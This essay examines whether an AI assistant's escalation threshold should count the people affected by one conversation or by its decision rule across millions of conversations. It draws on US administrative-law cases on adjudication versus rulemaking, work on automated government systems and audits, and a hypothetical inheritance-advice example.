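# Counting affected people when one AI decision rule runs across millions of interactions

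## Two ways to count, and the legal distinction behind them

In the design of AI systems, escalation means passing a decision from the AI to a person or a collective body before the decision takes effect or continues. One natural criterion for when to escalate is the number of people affected. Under this number-affected test, the AI decides small matters alone, and people step in when a decision affects more than a set number of others. The test fits the common view that a choice for thousands calls for more care than a choice for three, and statutes on other subjects use similar numerical thresholds. But the number is hard to determine when a system holds millions of conversations. One conversation may affect a handful of people, while the AI's settled way of answering all conversations of that type may affect as many people as live in a small country.

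In a hypothetical case, people ask an AI assistant whether to divide an inheritance equally among the heirs or according to need. Each conversation affects 4 relatives, and there are 2 million such conversations a year. The developer requires review of any decision that affects more than 1,000 people. Whether the assistant's answer needs review depends on whether the developer counts the 4 people affected by one conversation or the 8 million affected over a year.

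That depends on what counts as the decision. An instance is one interaction in which the AI gives an answer or takes an action, here one conversation about one estate. The instance-level count is the number of people that instance affects. Here it is 4, and the answer goes out without review. A decision rule is the stable way an AI responds to a class of similar situations, such as recommending equal shares unless the family gives a strong reason against them. The rule-level count is the number of people affected by all the instances in which the AI applies the same rule. Here it is 4 × 2,000,000, or 8 million, which is 8,000 times the threshold. If the conversations arrive at an even pace, the running total passes 1,000 a little over an hour into the year.

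Developers write down some decision rules, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude, while others take shape only in training. Even a written principle leaves room for interpretation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that under a principle such as "minimize harm" a model may consider only physical harm, or emotional and reputational harm as well, and may switch between the two readings unpredictably. For counting purposes, the rule is therefore the AI's actual pattern of response, whatever the developer wrote. The figure of 8 million assumes that this pattern is steady and that no relative comes up in more than one conversation.

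### Reached, affected and harmed

Both counts are almost certainly too high because they treat every relative as affected. Some families will ignore the assistant. In others, the heirs are about equally well off, so dividing by need gives the same result as dividing equally. It therefore helps to distinguish three groups. People are reached if they encounter the rule, affected if their outcome differs from what an alternative rule would have given them, and harmed if the rule leaves them worse off.

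Suppose that half of the families follow the assistant's recommendation, and that in half of those families one of the four heirs is much needier than the others. The choice of rule then matters in 500,000 families and affects 2 million heirs. Suppose also that each of these estates is worth $400,000. Equal division gives each heir $100,000, while division by need gives the needy heir $220,000 and the others $60,000 each.

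| Compared with the other rule | Assistant recommends equal shares | Assistant recommends division by need |
|---|---|---|
| Reached | 8 million | 8 million |
| Affected | 2 million | 2 million |
| Harmed | 500,000, each by $120,000 | 1.5 million, each by $40,000 |

The number of people affected is the same whichever rule the assistant follows, because it depends only on the difference between the two. The number harmed triples when the assistant switches from equal division to division by need, although the losses in every family total $120,000 under either rule. A developer who escalated by counting the harmed would therefore be quicker to question division by need, only because more people lose and each loses less. Counting the affected avoids this bias, but the developer must first name the alternative rule to compare against.

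### Two tax cases from Denver

Lawyers have long dealt with public decisions that can seem small or enormous depending on how they are viewed. In the United States, they usually do so by distinguishing adjudication from rulemaking. An agency is a public body, such as a tax board or a health department, that carries out tasks a legislature has given it. It adjudicates when it decides about particular parties based on facts about them, and it makes a rule when it sets a general standard for future cases. A health department adjudicates when it closes one restaurant because an inspector found mice in the kitchen, and the owner can dispute that finding. The department makes a rule when it sets the temperature at which all restaurants must store meat.

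He and colleagues apply this distinction to AI. They compare writing principles for a model to legislation or agency rulemaking, and the training steps in which a model judges responses against those principles to adjudication. They are concerned with consistent interpretation, but the question of numbers is clearer in the law's classic pair of cases, both of which began as disputes over property taxes in Denver. The two cases concerned the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids a state to take a person's property without due process of law.

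The earlier dispute was about a paving bill. Denver's charter allowed a board of public works to have a street paved if the owners of most of the frontage petitioned for it, and to spread the cost over the lots that benefited. In the Eighth Avenue paving district, the board finished the work and assigned each lot a share of the cost. The city clerk gave owners thirty days to file written complaints and assured them that the city council would hear these. In January 1900, Wolfe Londoner, Dennis Sheedy and others filed a protest with eleven objections. They argued, among other things, that lots with equal charges had not gained equally from the paving and that the assessment was "outrageously large". The council then met in a special session without notifying them, declared that nobody had objected to the apportionment, and confirmed it.

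Justice Moody (1908), writing for the Supreme Court in *Londoner v. City and County of Denver*, held the assessment void. When a legislature leaves a subordinate body to decide whether a tax is due, how much and from whom, the taxpayer must have an opportunity to be heard before the charge becomes final. Filing written objections was not enough, because the owners had a right to support them by "argument however brief" and, if need be, by informal proof. It also mattered that Colorado law barred the owners from raising the same objections in court.

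Moody treated the decision to pave the street differently. The council could conclusively decide that a proper petition existed, without notifying any landowner, as long as the owners later got a hearing on the assessment. Paving one street therefore involved a general decision that required no hearing and a separate decision for each lot that required one.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented in that case, and seven years later he wrote the opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915). Two state boards had ordered a 40 percent increase in the valuation of all taxable property in Denver. A company that owned real estate in the city sued because it had not been given a chance to be heard. For the purposes of the decision, Holmes assumed that the boards had not heard from the owners, the assessor, or anyone else on behalf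 of the city. He also granted that the order might be unjust if some property was already assessed at its full value. The Court still ruled against the company, with no justice dissenting.

Holmes argued that once a rule applies to more than a few people, it is impracticable to give each of them a direct voice in its adoption, and that the Constitution does not require public business to be done in a town meeting. Legislatures pass general statutes that hurt people, "sometimes to the point of ruin", without giving them a hearing. These people are protected by "their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule". If the state had simply doubled the tax rate, nobody would suppose that each taxpayer had a constitutional right to argue against the increase first, and raising every valuation by the same proportion has much the same effect. Holmes wrote that "there must be a limit to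 individual argument" or government could not go on.

Holmes wrote that the paving case was different because it had involved "a relatively small number of persons", who were "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds".

This contains two tests, though readers often take it as one. The first is how many people a decision affects, and the second is whether it affects them on individual grounds, meaning because of something about each of them. The impracticability argument depends on numbers, since a board cannot listen to a whole city, while the tax-rate argument depends on grounds and would hold even for a town with six taxpayers. The Court did not have to choose between them in *Bi-Metallic*, because Denver's property owners were both numerous and, for the purpose at hand, alike.

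The opinion suggests which of the two is more fundamental, though. Holmes could assume that the owners "all stand alike" only because any owner whose valuation was out of line with the general level had already had a chance to protest and appeal. The same owners could get a hearing on whether their own houses were overvalued, but not on whether the 40 percent increase overvalued Denver as a whole. Because the number of owners was the same in both cases, it is hard to see how number alone could explain the difference.

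### The statutory definitions

Congress later put the distinction into the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies act. The National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act* defines a rule as an "agency statement of general or particular applicability and future ..." that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. The definition includes the approval of future rates, wages and prices. Adjudication is the process that produces an order. The same section, as it appears in OpenJurist's *5 USC 551*, defines an order as an agency's final disposition of a matter other than rulemaking but including licensing.

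These definitions contain no number, and the words "or particular" allow a rule to concern a single party, as when an agency approves a price in advance for one company. Another federal statute, in the version on CustomsMobile, excludes "any rule of particular applicability" from its own definition of a rule, including rules that approve or prescribe future rates. Congress would have had no reason to exclude such rules if none existed.

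Specialists have never much liked the phrase. ACUS (1973), the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, endorsed an American Bar Association proposal to delete "or particular", on the condition that a matter can count as general even if it now applies to only one person or a few, as long as others may join the class later. The Conference gave the example of smoke emission standards. A limit on smoke from a certain kind of plant is a general standard even when only one such plant exists, because somebody may build another.

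Congress did not take the advice. ACUS's *Administrative Procedure Act*, a guide to the statute, still calls the wording confusing. It instead describes rulemaking as general, forward-looking and concerned with policy, and adjudication as determining past and present rights and liabilities. The guide says the line is not always clear. Agencies do many different things, and they can announce a policy while deciding a case.

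On this evidence, the number of people affected is usually a good sign of the distinction but does not define it. Rules usually cover many people, and individual decisions usually cover few. Citron's *Technological Due Process*, a 2008 law review article about automated government systems, uses number as a working definition. It defines "rulemaking" as agency action that affects the rights and duties of a large number of people, and "adjudication" as action against people in their individual capacity. This pairing is convenient, but as the cases between the two show, the first definition depends on how many people are affected and the second on whether the action is against them as individuals.

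| | Decision rests on facts about each person | Decision treats everyone in the class alike |
|---|---|---|
| Few people | Paving charges in Denver: each owner can demand a hearing | Smoke limit for an open class with one plant so far: rulemaking |
| Many people | Denver owners who dispute their own valuations: each can protest and appeal | 40 percent rise for all of Denver: no individual hearing |

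Many cases fall in the lower left cell. Citron notes that agencies distribute benefits to tens of millions of people, and they decide each claim on the claimant's own facts. The backlog of discrimination charges at the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission grew from 6,133 in 1966 to 130,000 in 1977, according to one of the article's footnotes. A backlog that large is a serious administrative problem, but each charge in it is still a separate case.

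A number-affected test would misread some cases of both mixed kinds. Suppose one very large estate has 5,000 heirs, and an assistant must propose a share for each based on age, health and past gifts. The instance-level count is 5,000, so the test requires escalation, even though everything in dispute is individual. By contrast, when the first family asks the ordinary inheritance question, the rule has affected only 4 people. But the class is open because nobody could list the families who will ask next month, so the assistant's answer is already general by the Conference's criterion. This is an inference from the statute's history, and no court has applied it to a chatbot, but it suggests that the developer could know a decision rule was at work before any count passed 1,000.

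### Facts about parties and facts about the world

The usual explanation for the weight given to individual grounds is based on what kind of facts a decision needs and who is likely to know them. Administrative lawyers, following the scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, distinguish adjudicative facts from legislative facts. Adjudicative facts are about the parties, such as who did what, when, and with what result. Legislative facts are general facts that help someone choose a law or policy. How much the paving added to the value of Londoner's corner lot is an adjudicative fact, and Londoner is well placed to give evidence on it. Whether assessors across Denver had been undervaluing property is a legislative fact. An owner may have strong views about it but knows no more than other owners do, so a thousand hearings would mostly repeat the same argument.

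The inheritance question involves both kinds of facts. The adjudicative facts are that one daughter gave up her job to nurse her father, a brother has a disability, and a third child never repaid a loan. The legislative facts are general, such as whether unequal bequests tend to set siblings against each other and how often families who ask for advice leave out something important. The person asking can describe the family's circumstances, perhaps with some bias, but the general facts have to come from outside the conversation.

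A dispute about boxcars shows how the distinction works under the statute. American railroads had long run short of freight cars in certain regions and seasons. The Interstate Commerce Commission, their federal regulator, wanted railroads to return each other's cars sooner and buy more of their own. It required the larger railroads to report supply and demand at sample stations on selected days over twelve four-week periods. In December 1969 it published a tentative plan to make railroads pay an extra daily charge for using another company's standard boxcars, and it allowed 60 days for written statements. The Florida East Coast and Seaboard Coast Line railroads objected and asked for an oral hearing. The Commission refused and issued its supplemental report in April 1970, with some modifications to the plan.

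A lower court set the order aside. The Supreme Court reversed that judgment by six to two in *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway Co*, with Justice Rehnquist (1973) writing for the majority. The statute under which the Commission acted required a "hearing", but the Court held that the chance to comment in writing met that requirement for a rule of this kind. The railroads had made no constitutional claim, so the decision concerns the meaning of statutes, but Rehnquist used the two Denver cases to illustrate the "basic distinction" between making policy-type rules and settling disputed facts in particular cases. The charge applied across the board, and the Commission had not singled out any railroad for its particular circumstances. It had used factual inferences to reach a "basically legislative-type judgment" for the future.

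Florida East Coast argued that it and other terminating carriers, the railroads on which shipments end, should have been treated differently from the rest. Rehnquist replied that an order is still general even if it disadvantages some railroads more than others. By the same reasoning, the default of equal shares in the inheritance example is still one general rule, even though it costs the neediest heir $120,000 and benefits the other three. Uneven effects are a reason to examine the rule closely, but they do not turn it into 2 million separate judgments about particular heirs.

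The railroads received a procedure called notice and comment, which they thought too thin. Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which Rehnquist reprints in a footnote, sets out its terms. The agency publishes a notice stating its legal authority and either the proposed rule or the issues involved. Anyone interested may submit data, views or arguments. The agency must consider the relevant material and issue the final rule with a concise statement of its basis and purpose, normally at least thirty days before the rule takes effect. Afterwards, any interested person may petition to have the rule changed or repealed. There are sizeable exceptions. The text on GovInfo exempts general statements of policy and interpretative rules, for example, and lets agencies skip the procedure when they find good cause to think it impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

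### What a large number changes

In these cases, an individual had less right to be heard when the decision affected more people. Londoner, with a bill for one lot, had a right to argue before the council. The Bi-Metallic company, one owner among all those in the city, had no right to argue before anybody. When a decision affects many people in the same position, general political control replaces the individual hearing, and people influence the rule through those who make it. Notice and comment, which Congress added by statute, also obliges officials to consider objections before they act, but it gives no commenter a vote or a personal hearing.

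The law distinguishes two kinds of review, and the distinction applies to escalation by a fairly direct inference. In individual review, a person who has the facts of one case examines that case. In collective review, a body or procedure that represents the people affected by a decision rule examines the rule. A number-affected test does not distinguish between them and determines only whether a decision gets reviewed. Suppose the inheritance answer passes the threshold of 1,000 because of its rule-level count, and the system sends the conversation to a human reviewer. The reviewer learns about the daughter who nursed her father and can judge whether equal shares would be unfair to her. The transcript won't help much in judging the issue that triggered the review, whether equal shares are a good default for 8 million people. A citizens' panel could consider that broader question but could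 not help the daughter with her own case.

So a designer who writes "escalate above 1,000" also needs to name the reviewer, and the right reviewer depends on whether the doubt is about this family or about the default.

The cases also differ in timing. Moody required the hearing before the charge became final, because a lien on a particular lot is hard to undo. *Bi-Metallic* relies on political control, which may come long afterwards, at the next election. The boxcar order fell between the two, since written comments came first and the Commission said it would consider changes once it had operating experience. Escalation can follow either pattern, because it covers decisions already running as well as those yet to take effect. A family about to sign a settlement needs review before it signs, but if a default has already shaped a million answers, review can only come before the default continues.

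### Private developers

The analogy is limited because an AI developer is usually a private company, which owes none of these duties. The council in *Londoner* had to hear the owners because, in Moody's words, it "represents the State", and the Administrative Procedure Act applies to agencies. A company that decides how its assistant will talk about inheritances need not publish the default, invite comments on it, give reasons for it or hear from any heirs. The cases only supply reasons that a developer might find persuasive.

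The situation is different when a public agency uses the system itself. Citron describes automated systems that ended people's Medicaid and food stamp benefits, flagged parents as owing child support and kept travelers off planes. Programmers routinely changed benefit rules while translating them into code, and so made new policy unintentionally. Citron argues that these systems combine adjudication with rulemaking without the safeguards of either. Affected people got poor notice or none, and the public had no chance to comment on the rules in the code.

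The same article identifies a counting problem in American due process law. To decide how much procedure a person is due, courts weigh costs against benefits under a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. Working out a computer system's logic is expensive, and the expense is largely fixed, while the benefit of correcting an error in that logic accumulates over every later case the system would have got wrong. A court with one claimant before it will tend to weigh the whole rule-level cost against only a small, instance-level part of the benefit, and Citron concludes that the test is ill-equipped for the comparison.

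Holmes could reasonably deny owners a hearing because they had some power over the people who made the rule. The heirs in the inheritance example have no such political power over a private developer, whose managers they do not elect. The heir who typed the question can at least switch to another assistant, but the other relatives may never have used the original one and may not know that anyone consulted it. Developers have tried partial substitutes for political control. He and colleagues describe an exercise in which around 1,000 American adults submitted over 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes on principles for an Anthropic model. The exercise resembles notice and comment more than an election, and the company ran it by choice. He and colleagues also observe that many of the proposed principles were too vague to be upheld as law, and that the training process keeps no equivalent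 of the legislative record that helps judges interpret a statute.

A skeptic can reply that the heirs need less protection because the paving charge was a lien on Londoner's land, whereas the assistant only gives advice that a family can ignore. This is a fair point about a single family, and it weakens any claim that the heirs are owed a hearing. It is a weaker defense of the rule as a whole. If half of 2 million families follow the recommendation, as in the table above, the default moves a great deal of money every year without compelling anyone. The reply also doesn't apply when the AI acts instead of advising, for instance by making the transfers itself.

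## The case for counting in each interaction

A developer might accept that a default moves a great deal of money and still count only the people each conversation affects. The assistant then compares this instance-level count with the threshold, so it answers the ordinary family, whose count is 4, and escalates the estate with 5,000 heirs. On this view, repetition does not make a small decision a large one, so the fact that other families will ask the same question is no reason to escalate this one. The developer can still send a conversation to a human reviewer when a step is hard to undo, and can still test the default before release.

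None of the writers whose arguments support this position states it as a rule for AI escalation. A defender has to assemble the rule from what they wrote about agencies, decision software and audits, and infer the rest.

### The facts of one family

A good answer depends largely on facts that come up only in the conversation. Suppose two families ask, in nearly the same words, whether a daughter who lived with her father for six years should inherit more than her brothers. In one family she gave up a job to nurse him, and in the other he supported her and she paid no rent. The sensible answers differ, and only someone who asks a few more questions will find out which situation the family is in.

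In *Back to Basics*, a 1981 essay for the magazine *Regulation*, Scalia, then a law professor, argued that making policy by general rule encourages agency officials to decide in the abstract, without a detailed situation in front of them that might clarify the facts and what would be fair.

Legal systems often leave room for such details on purpose. Strandburg, in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), distinguishes rule-like criteria, which specify in advance what facts matter and how, from standard-like criteria, which leave the decision-maker to judge what is relevant. Many American states combine the two in their drunk-driving laws. A driver above a set blood alcohol level counts as intoxicated, and below that level someone has to assess the driver's condition. "Equal shares unless the family gives a strong reason against them" also combines a rule with a standard.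 Judging whether a reason is strong is the hard part, and it requires hearing the family's own story.

Still, the facts don't determine how much weight each should get. Even if the assistant knows every relevant fact about all four heirs, it has to choose between equal shares and division by need. Asking the family more questions can't settle that choice, because it depends on a general view about need and equality that the assistant brings to every such family. The argument therefore supports careful individual answers, but it doesn't show that the view behind them can go unreviewed.

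### The assistant's limited view

Counting within each interaction is also more practical, because an assistant deciding whether to escalate can see only its own conversation. It can count the relatives a user mentions, but it can't count the other conversations about inheritances that day, so it lacks the information to apply a test that depends on the number of those conversations.

But the developer can estimate how often a situation comes up. Suppose the system holds a billion conversations a year, and the developer's staff find that 20 in a random sample of 10,000 concern dividing an inheritance. That suggests about 2 million such conversations a year. With only 20 cases in the sample, the true figure could easily be 1.5 million or 3 million, but the uncertainty hardly matters, because with four heirs each, 251 conversations are enough to pass a threshold of 1,000 people. The developer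 can do this calculation once and tell the assistant the result, or act on it without involving the assistant.

Strandburg's account of large decision systems helps explain why the assistant's ignorance of the totals proves little. Such systems divide the work among those who set goals, those who turn the goals into criteria, and those who apply the criteria to cases. The commission that writes sentencing guidelines needs to know how many similar defendants courts will sentence that year, but a judge sentencing one of them doesn't. By analogy, the assistant's limited view is a reason to give the rule-level count to the developer. It is a reason to drop the count only if the developer can't see the totals either, as may happen when a business runs the model on its own machines and keeps the records private.

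### The comparison with professionals

A defender can answer that nobody counts this way for human advisers. A lawyer who handles 100 estates a year, with four heirs each, would pass the threshold of 1,000 people halfway through the third year of practice and reach 12,000 after thirty years. The lawyer may have settled habits, such as steering families toward equal shares, and no panel examines them. Doctors and mediators face the same dilemma week after week and decide it each time for the people in the room. If repetition doesn't make their advice a public matter, it is fair to ask why it should make an assistant's advice one.

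Professionals work under standards that other people set collectively. Lawyers need a license, follow a code of conduct and can face a malpractice suit. Legislatures also set the default shares that relatives receive when somebody dies without a will. Lawyers can apply their own judgment in each case partly because others have reviewed the general framework. The comparison with lawyers therefore supports leaving individual conversations uninterrupted, but it also suggests that somebody should examine the assistant's default.

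The comparison with a lone professional also leaves out the differences of opinion among professionals. At 100 estates a year each, 2 million conversations would take 20,000 lawyers, who would disagree about the daughter who nursed her father. A family that disliked one lawyer's approach could find another. A single assistant replaces that range of opinion with one settled pattern.

### People whom general categories miss

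Examining the general rule also has a weakness, because broad categories can hide harm to people who don't fit them. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) makes this argument about audits, in which researchers test a system's outputs for harm. The August 2026 position paper, which presents no new experiment, covers assistants that adapt to each user over time. It focuses on experiential harms, which users can recognize for themselves and report as distressing. Cha argues that many audit methods rest on three assumptions that personalized systems undermine.

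Auditors may be unable to specify a personalized assistant's harms outside real use, because its answers depend on its history with a user. They typically send prepared prompts to a model that has no memory of earlier conversations, and they vary a name or a dialect to compare how it treats different groups. This suited older recommendation systems, which chose from a fixed list, so auditors could repeat a test and enumerate the outputs. The version of a personalized assistant that they test may behave differently from the one somebody has been talking to for a year.

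Auditors also tend to assume that members of a demographic group experience harm in the same way. Cha describes two users from one group who read the same reply differently, so that it harms only one of them, and notes that a further trait such as low income can add its own harms. Testing every subgroup soon becomes impossible, because ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations and twenty produce more than a million.

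The remaining assumption is that harm stays the same over time. A user may at first enjoy food recommendations from their own culture and later see them as stereotyping. A single audit before release would record only the earlier reaction.

Cha describes a personalized model as having a family of behaviors that keeps changing, where an older system had one stable behavior. If this is right, the rule-level count has a further problem, because the figure of 8 million heirs depends on a steady pattern across 2 million conversations. If the assistant recommends equal shares to some users and division by need to others because of their histories, there may be no single rule to count across. But an assistant that changes its tone from user to user while always recommending equal shares still has one rule about money.

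Strandburg gives another reason to distrust advance review, and it applies even without personalization. People who write ordinary rules can read them over, imagine how they might go wrong in odd cases, and redraft them. When the rule is an inscrutable model, one too complicated for people to follow, reviewers can inspect its training data and test results but not its logic. They also can't calculate how well it will handle cases that nobody has yet seen.

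A test can easily miss rare cases. Suppose that in one family in a thousand, an heir with a disability would lose public benefits if given an equal share outright. That is 2,000 families a year in the inheritance example. A random test set of 500 estates would have about a 61 percent chance of containing no such family, so the evaluators could report excellent results without having seen the problem. But in a real conversation, the heir's sister may mention the benefits.

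This seems to be the best argument for attending to single interactions, though it gives less support for counting the people affected in them. The family with the disabled heir still has an instance-level count of 4, the same as any other, so a test based on the number affected wouldn't flag the answer. A criterion about the facts, such as escalating whenever advice might cause somebody to lose their benefits, would catch the problem. Even then, a reviewer who sees one such family can't tell whether the assistant made the mistake once or makes it every time. Somebody has to compare cases to find out, and evaluators who know what to look for can then write test cases about disabled heirs instead of waiting for them to turn up.

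Human reviewers also face a problem that Strandburg raises about overriding a model. An official can apply a blood alcohol limit without knowing the reasons for it, but a judge can't sensibly depart from a recommended sentence without understanding its basis. Likewise, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether the assistant's recommendation already accounts for the benefits. Today's assistants can explain their recommendations, which helps, but the explanation may not match the process that produced the answer.

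Cha doesn't want to leave everything to the single interaction either. Users whose views differ from a system's defaults would have to correct it more often and reveal more about themselves to do so. Cha calls these asymmetries of labor and privacy and expects them to fall most heavily on marginalized groups. Cha therefore proposes letting users flag harm during a conversation and see descriptions of harm from people with similar experiences, which they could adopt, change or reject. Sharing these descriptions would pool information across conversations. This would still leave a gap for inheritances, because the proposal relies on users, and three of the four heirs may never have used the assistant.

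### Policy made one case at a time

American administrative law defends deciding case by case on a different ground, that nobody can foresee every problem well enough to write a rule for it. The leading authority for this defense is *SEC v. Chenery Corp.*, a 1947 U.S. Supreme Court decision.

A 1935 statute required the Securities and Exchange Commission to oversee the reorganization of companies that controlled public utilities, and to approve only plans that were "fair and equitable" to the people affected. While the Commission was considering plans for the Federal Water Service Corporation, the company's officers and directors bought some of its preferred stock on the open market. Under the plan proposed at the time, those shares would have converted into more than 10 percent of the new company's common stock. The managers hid nothing, and no law or regulation forbade the purchases. The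 Commission still refused to let them convert their shares as other holders could, and required them to give up the shares for what they had paid, plus interest.

The Court rejected this order in 1943 because the Commission had relied on earlier court decisions that didn't support it. The Commission then reached the same result, this time relying on the statute and its own experience with reorganizations. The managers argued that the Commission could at most issue a general rule against such purchases in the future, and that the rule could not apply to them.

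Justice Murphy's opinion upheld the second order. Murphy reasoned that an agency needs the power to decide case by case when it could not reasonably have foreseen a problem, when it has too little experience to turn a tentative judgment into a fixed rule, or when the problem is too specialized and variable for a general rule to capture. The choice between the two methods lies "primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency". Murphy accepted that the new standard applied to purchases already made, but observed that every case of first impression has a retroactive effect. A court has to weigh the harm of that effect against the harm of letting a result stand that defeats the statute.

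Murphy also wrote that agencies should fill the gaps in a statute "as much as possible" through rules for the future, so the opinion is less one-sided than its reputation suggests. Justice Jackson, in dissent, complained that the Court was deferring to the Commission's experience with a problem the Commission had never faced. He also objected that the Commission had declined to state any general rule, so its reasons for punishing one purchase and overlooking another stayed "locked in its own breast". A similar complaint applies to an assistant whose decision rule exists only as a pattern learned in training.

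Lawson and Postell, in *Why the Court Should Reexamine Administrative Law's Chenery II Doctrine*, contend that lawyers have read far too much into the decision. Only four justices signed Murphy's opinion, while one agreed only with the result, two dissented and two took no part. The Commission was also applying a statute that already required fairness, so on their reading the case doesn't let agencies freely invent law while deciding disputes. And "primarily" does not mean "exclusively", so courts can still require a general rule in some situations. Lawson and Postell also doubt that Congress can let an agency take people's property under a standard it creates in the same proceeding, though they concede that current doctrine is against them.

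A recent dispute shows one possible limit on making general policy while deciding a single case. In *Brown-Forman Corporation v. National Labor Relations Board* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed an order requiring a Kentucky distillery to bargain with a union that had lost its election by 45 votes to 14. The Board, which polices relations between employers and unions, had based the order on a standard from an earlier case called *Cemex*. The court refused to enforce the order because the Board had not needed the new standard to decide *Cemex*, according to Morgan Lewis' *Sixth Circuit Rejects the NLRB’s Cemex Bargaining Order Standard* (2026), a summary by a law firm that filed a brief for employer groups. On this view, an agency may develop policy while resolving a dispute but may not use the dispute to legislate for everyone else. Judge Mathis dissented, and Bloomberg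 Government's *Sixth Circuit Dumps NLRB’s Cemex Ruling to Police Elections* quotes the judge's view that Congress gave the Board "the power to make policy through adjudication". In May 2026, the Board asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Dinsmore's *NLRB Asks Sixth Circuit to Revisit its Rejection of Cemex*, so the limit may not last.

Murphy's three reasons have some appeal for an AI developer. Nobody drafting a default for inheritances will anticipate every family's situation, and a developer with a few months of experience may be wise not to fix the answer yet. As Scalia's essay describes, deciding cases lets an agency move from one concrete situation to the next and gradually form a more general principle. It also lets the agency act at once against a new kind of fraud, whereas having to write a rule first would leave the wrongdoer free to continue in the meantime.

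The same essay lists what people lose without a general rule. A general rule gives them warning, appears in one place and allows everyone to comment, whereas a decision between two parties can set the standard for a third who had no right to speak. Scalia also saw that a decision "speaking only to the circumstances of this particular case" still implies the same result whenever those circumstances recur, which they often do across 2 million conversations a year.

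The larger problem with the analogy is that case-by-case policy improves only if somebody learns from the cases. The Commission kept records, gave reasons and could treat the next company differently because of what it had learned from the last. An assistant can adapt to the family it is talking to, but what it learns from them doesn't normally carry over to the next family unless the developer uses it in later training. So the developer is in the Commission's position, and it has to look across many cases to learn from them.

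### Two million small decisions

Under the instance-level count, none of the 2 million ordinary conversations in the inheritance example goes to review. But when the assistant recommends equal shares, the 500,000 needy heirs lose a total of $60 billion a year.

Now suppose the developer releases an update and the assistant begins to recommend division by need. The same $60 billion moves the other way, so the developer has changed the outcome for 2 million people. The test doesn't detect this change, because the count is 4 in every conversation both before and after the update.

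A defender can reply that $60 billion is only a sum of separate family matters. Some moral theories support this by comparing people's claims one by one instead of adding them up. But the size of each person's loss would still matter under those theories, and the instance-level count doesn't measure it. The count is 4 whether a needy heir stands to lose $120,000 or the family is dividing a set of dishes.

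## The case for counting across the whole rule

If the developer counts across conversations, the $60 billion update needs review, because the choice between recommending equal shares and recommending division by need affects 2 million heirs a year, far more than the threshold of 1,000. The main argument for counting this way is that it describes the developer's choice more accurately, since a developer can't change the assistant's answer for one family without changing it for every family that describes itself in the same terms.

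### A thousand people sending one message

Anthropic has put a version of this idea into *Claude's Constitution*, the document it uses to train its Claude models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write there that Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices", because many people with different intentions and needs send it messages. They published the document in January 2026, and the version on Anthropic's website in late November opens with the same text apart from small edits.

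Their example is a question about which common household chemicals combine to make a dangerous gas. Claude usually can't verify who is asking or why, so they suggest that it imagine 1,000 users sending the same words. A few might intend harm, but most are probably curious or want to avoid an accident. The information is easy to find online and gives little help to anyone planning to misuse it. They conclude that Claude can probably tell people which chemicals to keep apart and why. It should be more hesitant if users ask for step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home, because they are more clearly seeking something harmful.

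Askell and colleagues think some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only 1 in 1,000 users, or 1 in 1 million, could use them to harm others. Other tasks are fine even if most people asking want to cause harm, because the possible damage is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

A short formula, which is an inference from this passage, shows how the reasoning works. Suppose that N people send a message, that a share p of them would misuse the answer, that each misuse does harm H, and that each of the other users gains a benefit B. Answering does more good than harm when

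N(1 − p)B > NpH, or equivalently H/B < (1 − p)/p.

If 1 in 1,000 users would misuse the answer, giving it does more good than harm only if one misuse does less than 999 times as much harm as an ordinary user gains. At 1 in 1 million, the limit is 999,999 times. A warning about bleach easily meets this condition at either rate, but a recipe for a weapon that could kill thousands of people would not.

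The number of senders, N, appears on both sides and cancels out, so the best answer is the same whether 1,000 people send the message or 10 million do. Claude can therefore reason about the whole group of senders without knowing how large it is. A test based on the number of people affected does depend on that size. The exercise therefore supports treating the answer as a rule, but it doesn't provide a count of the people affected across the whole rule. Askell and colleagues use it to work out what Claude should answer and don't present it as a way to decide when a person should take over.

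They do mention numbers in a separate list of factors that determine how much weight a possible harm deserves. The list includes "the breadth of the harm and how many people are affected", and they add that widescale societal harms are generally worse than contained ones. They don't specify whether Claude should count the people affected by one conversation or by all similar conversations, so this factor could count for almost nothing or for a great deal in the inheritance question.

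Other passages in Claude's constitution are clearly about the total effect across conversations. The constitution says that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It also describes Claude as in "an unusually repeated game", because a lie that seems justified in one conversation can damage people's trust in all the others. And it notes that Anthropic can see patterns across many interactions that a single conversation may not reveal, which fits the earlier suggestion that the developer rather than the assistant should do the counting.

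An assistant can treat its answers as policies and still answer people differently. Askell and colleagues want Claude to explain how to whittle a knife, but to refuse a user who adds that the knife is for killing his sister, and one policy covers both responses. Similarly, an assistant might recommend a larger share for a daughter who gave up her job to nurse her father and an equal share for a daughter whom he supported. Someone reviewing the rule would ask how much extra the assistant recommends for nursing, a question that comes up in every family with a similar history.

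### Hundreds of bad rules in Colorado

The constitution explains why a model might think in policies. The evidence that case-by-case review can miss a bad policy comes mostly from older government software. Citron argues that automated systems merge adjudication and rulemaking, two procedures that used to make up for each other's limits. A hearing let one person dispute the facts with the agency, and a public rulemaking settled policy questions so that people did not have to reopen them at every hearing.

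Her main example of what goes wrong when software merges the two is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which handled Medicaid, food stamps and other welfare benefits. The state launched it in September 2004 after only twenty days of trials in a few counties. By April 2007, programmers had built more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorized. Another denied Medicaid to pregnant women, and a third cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law.

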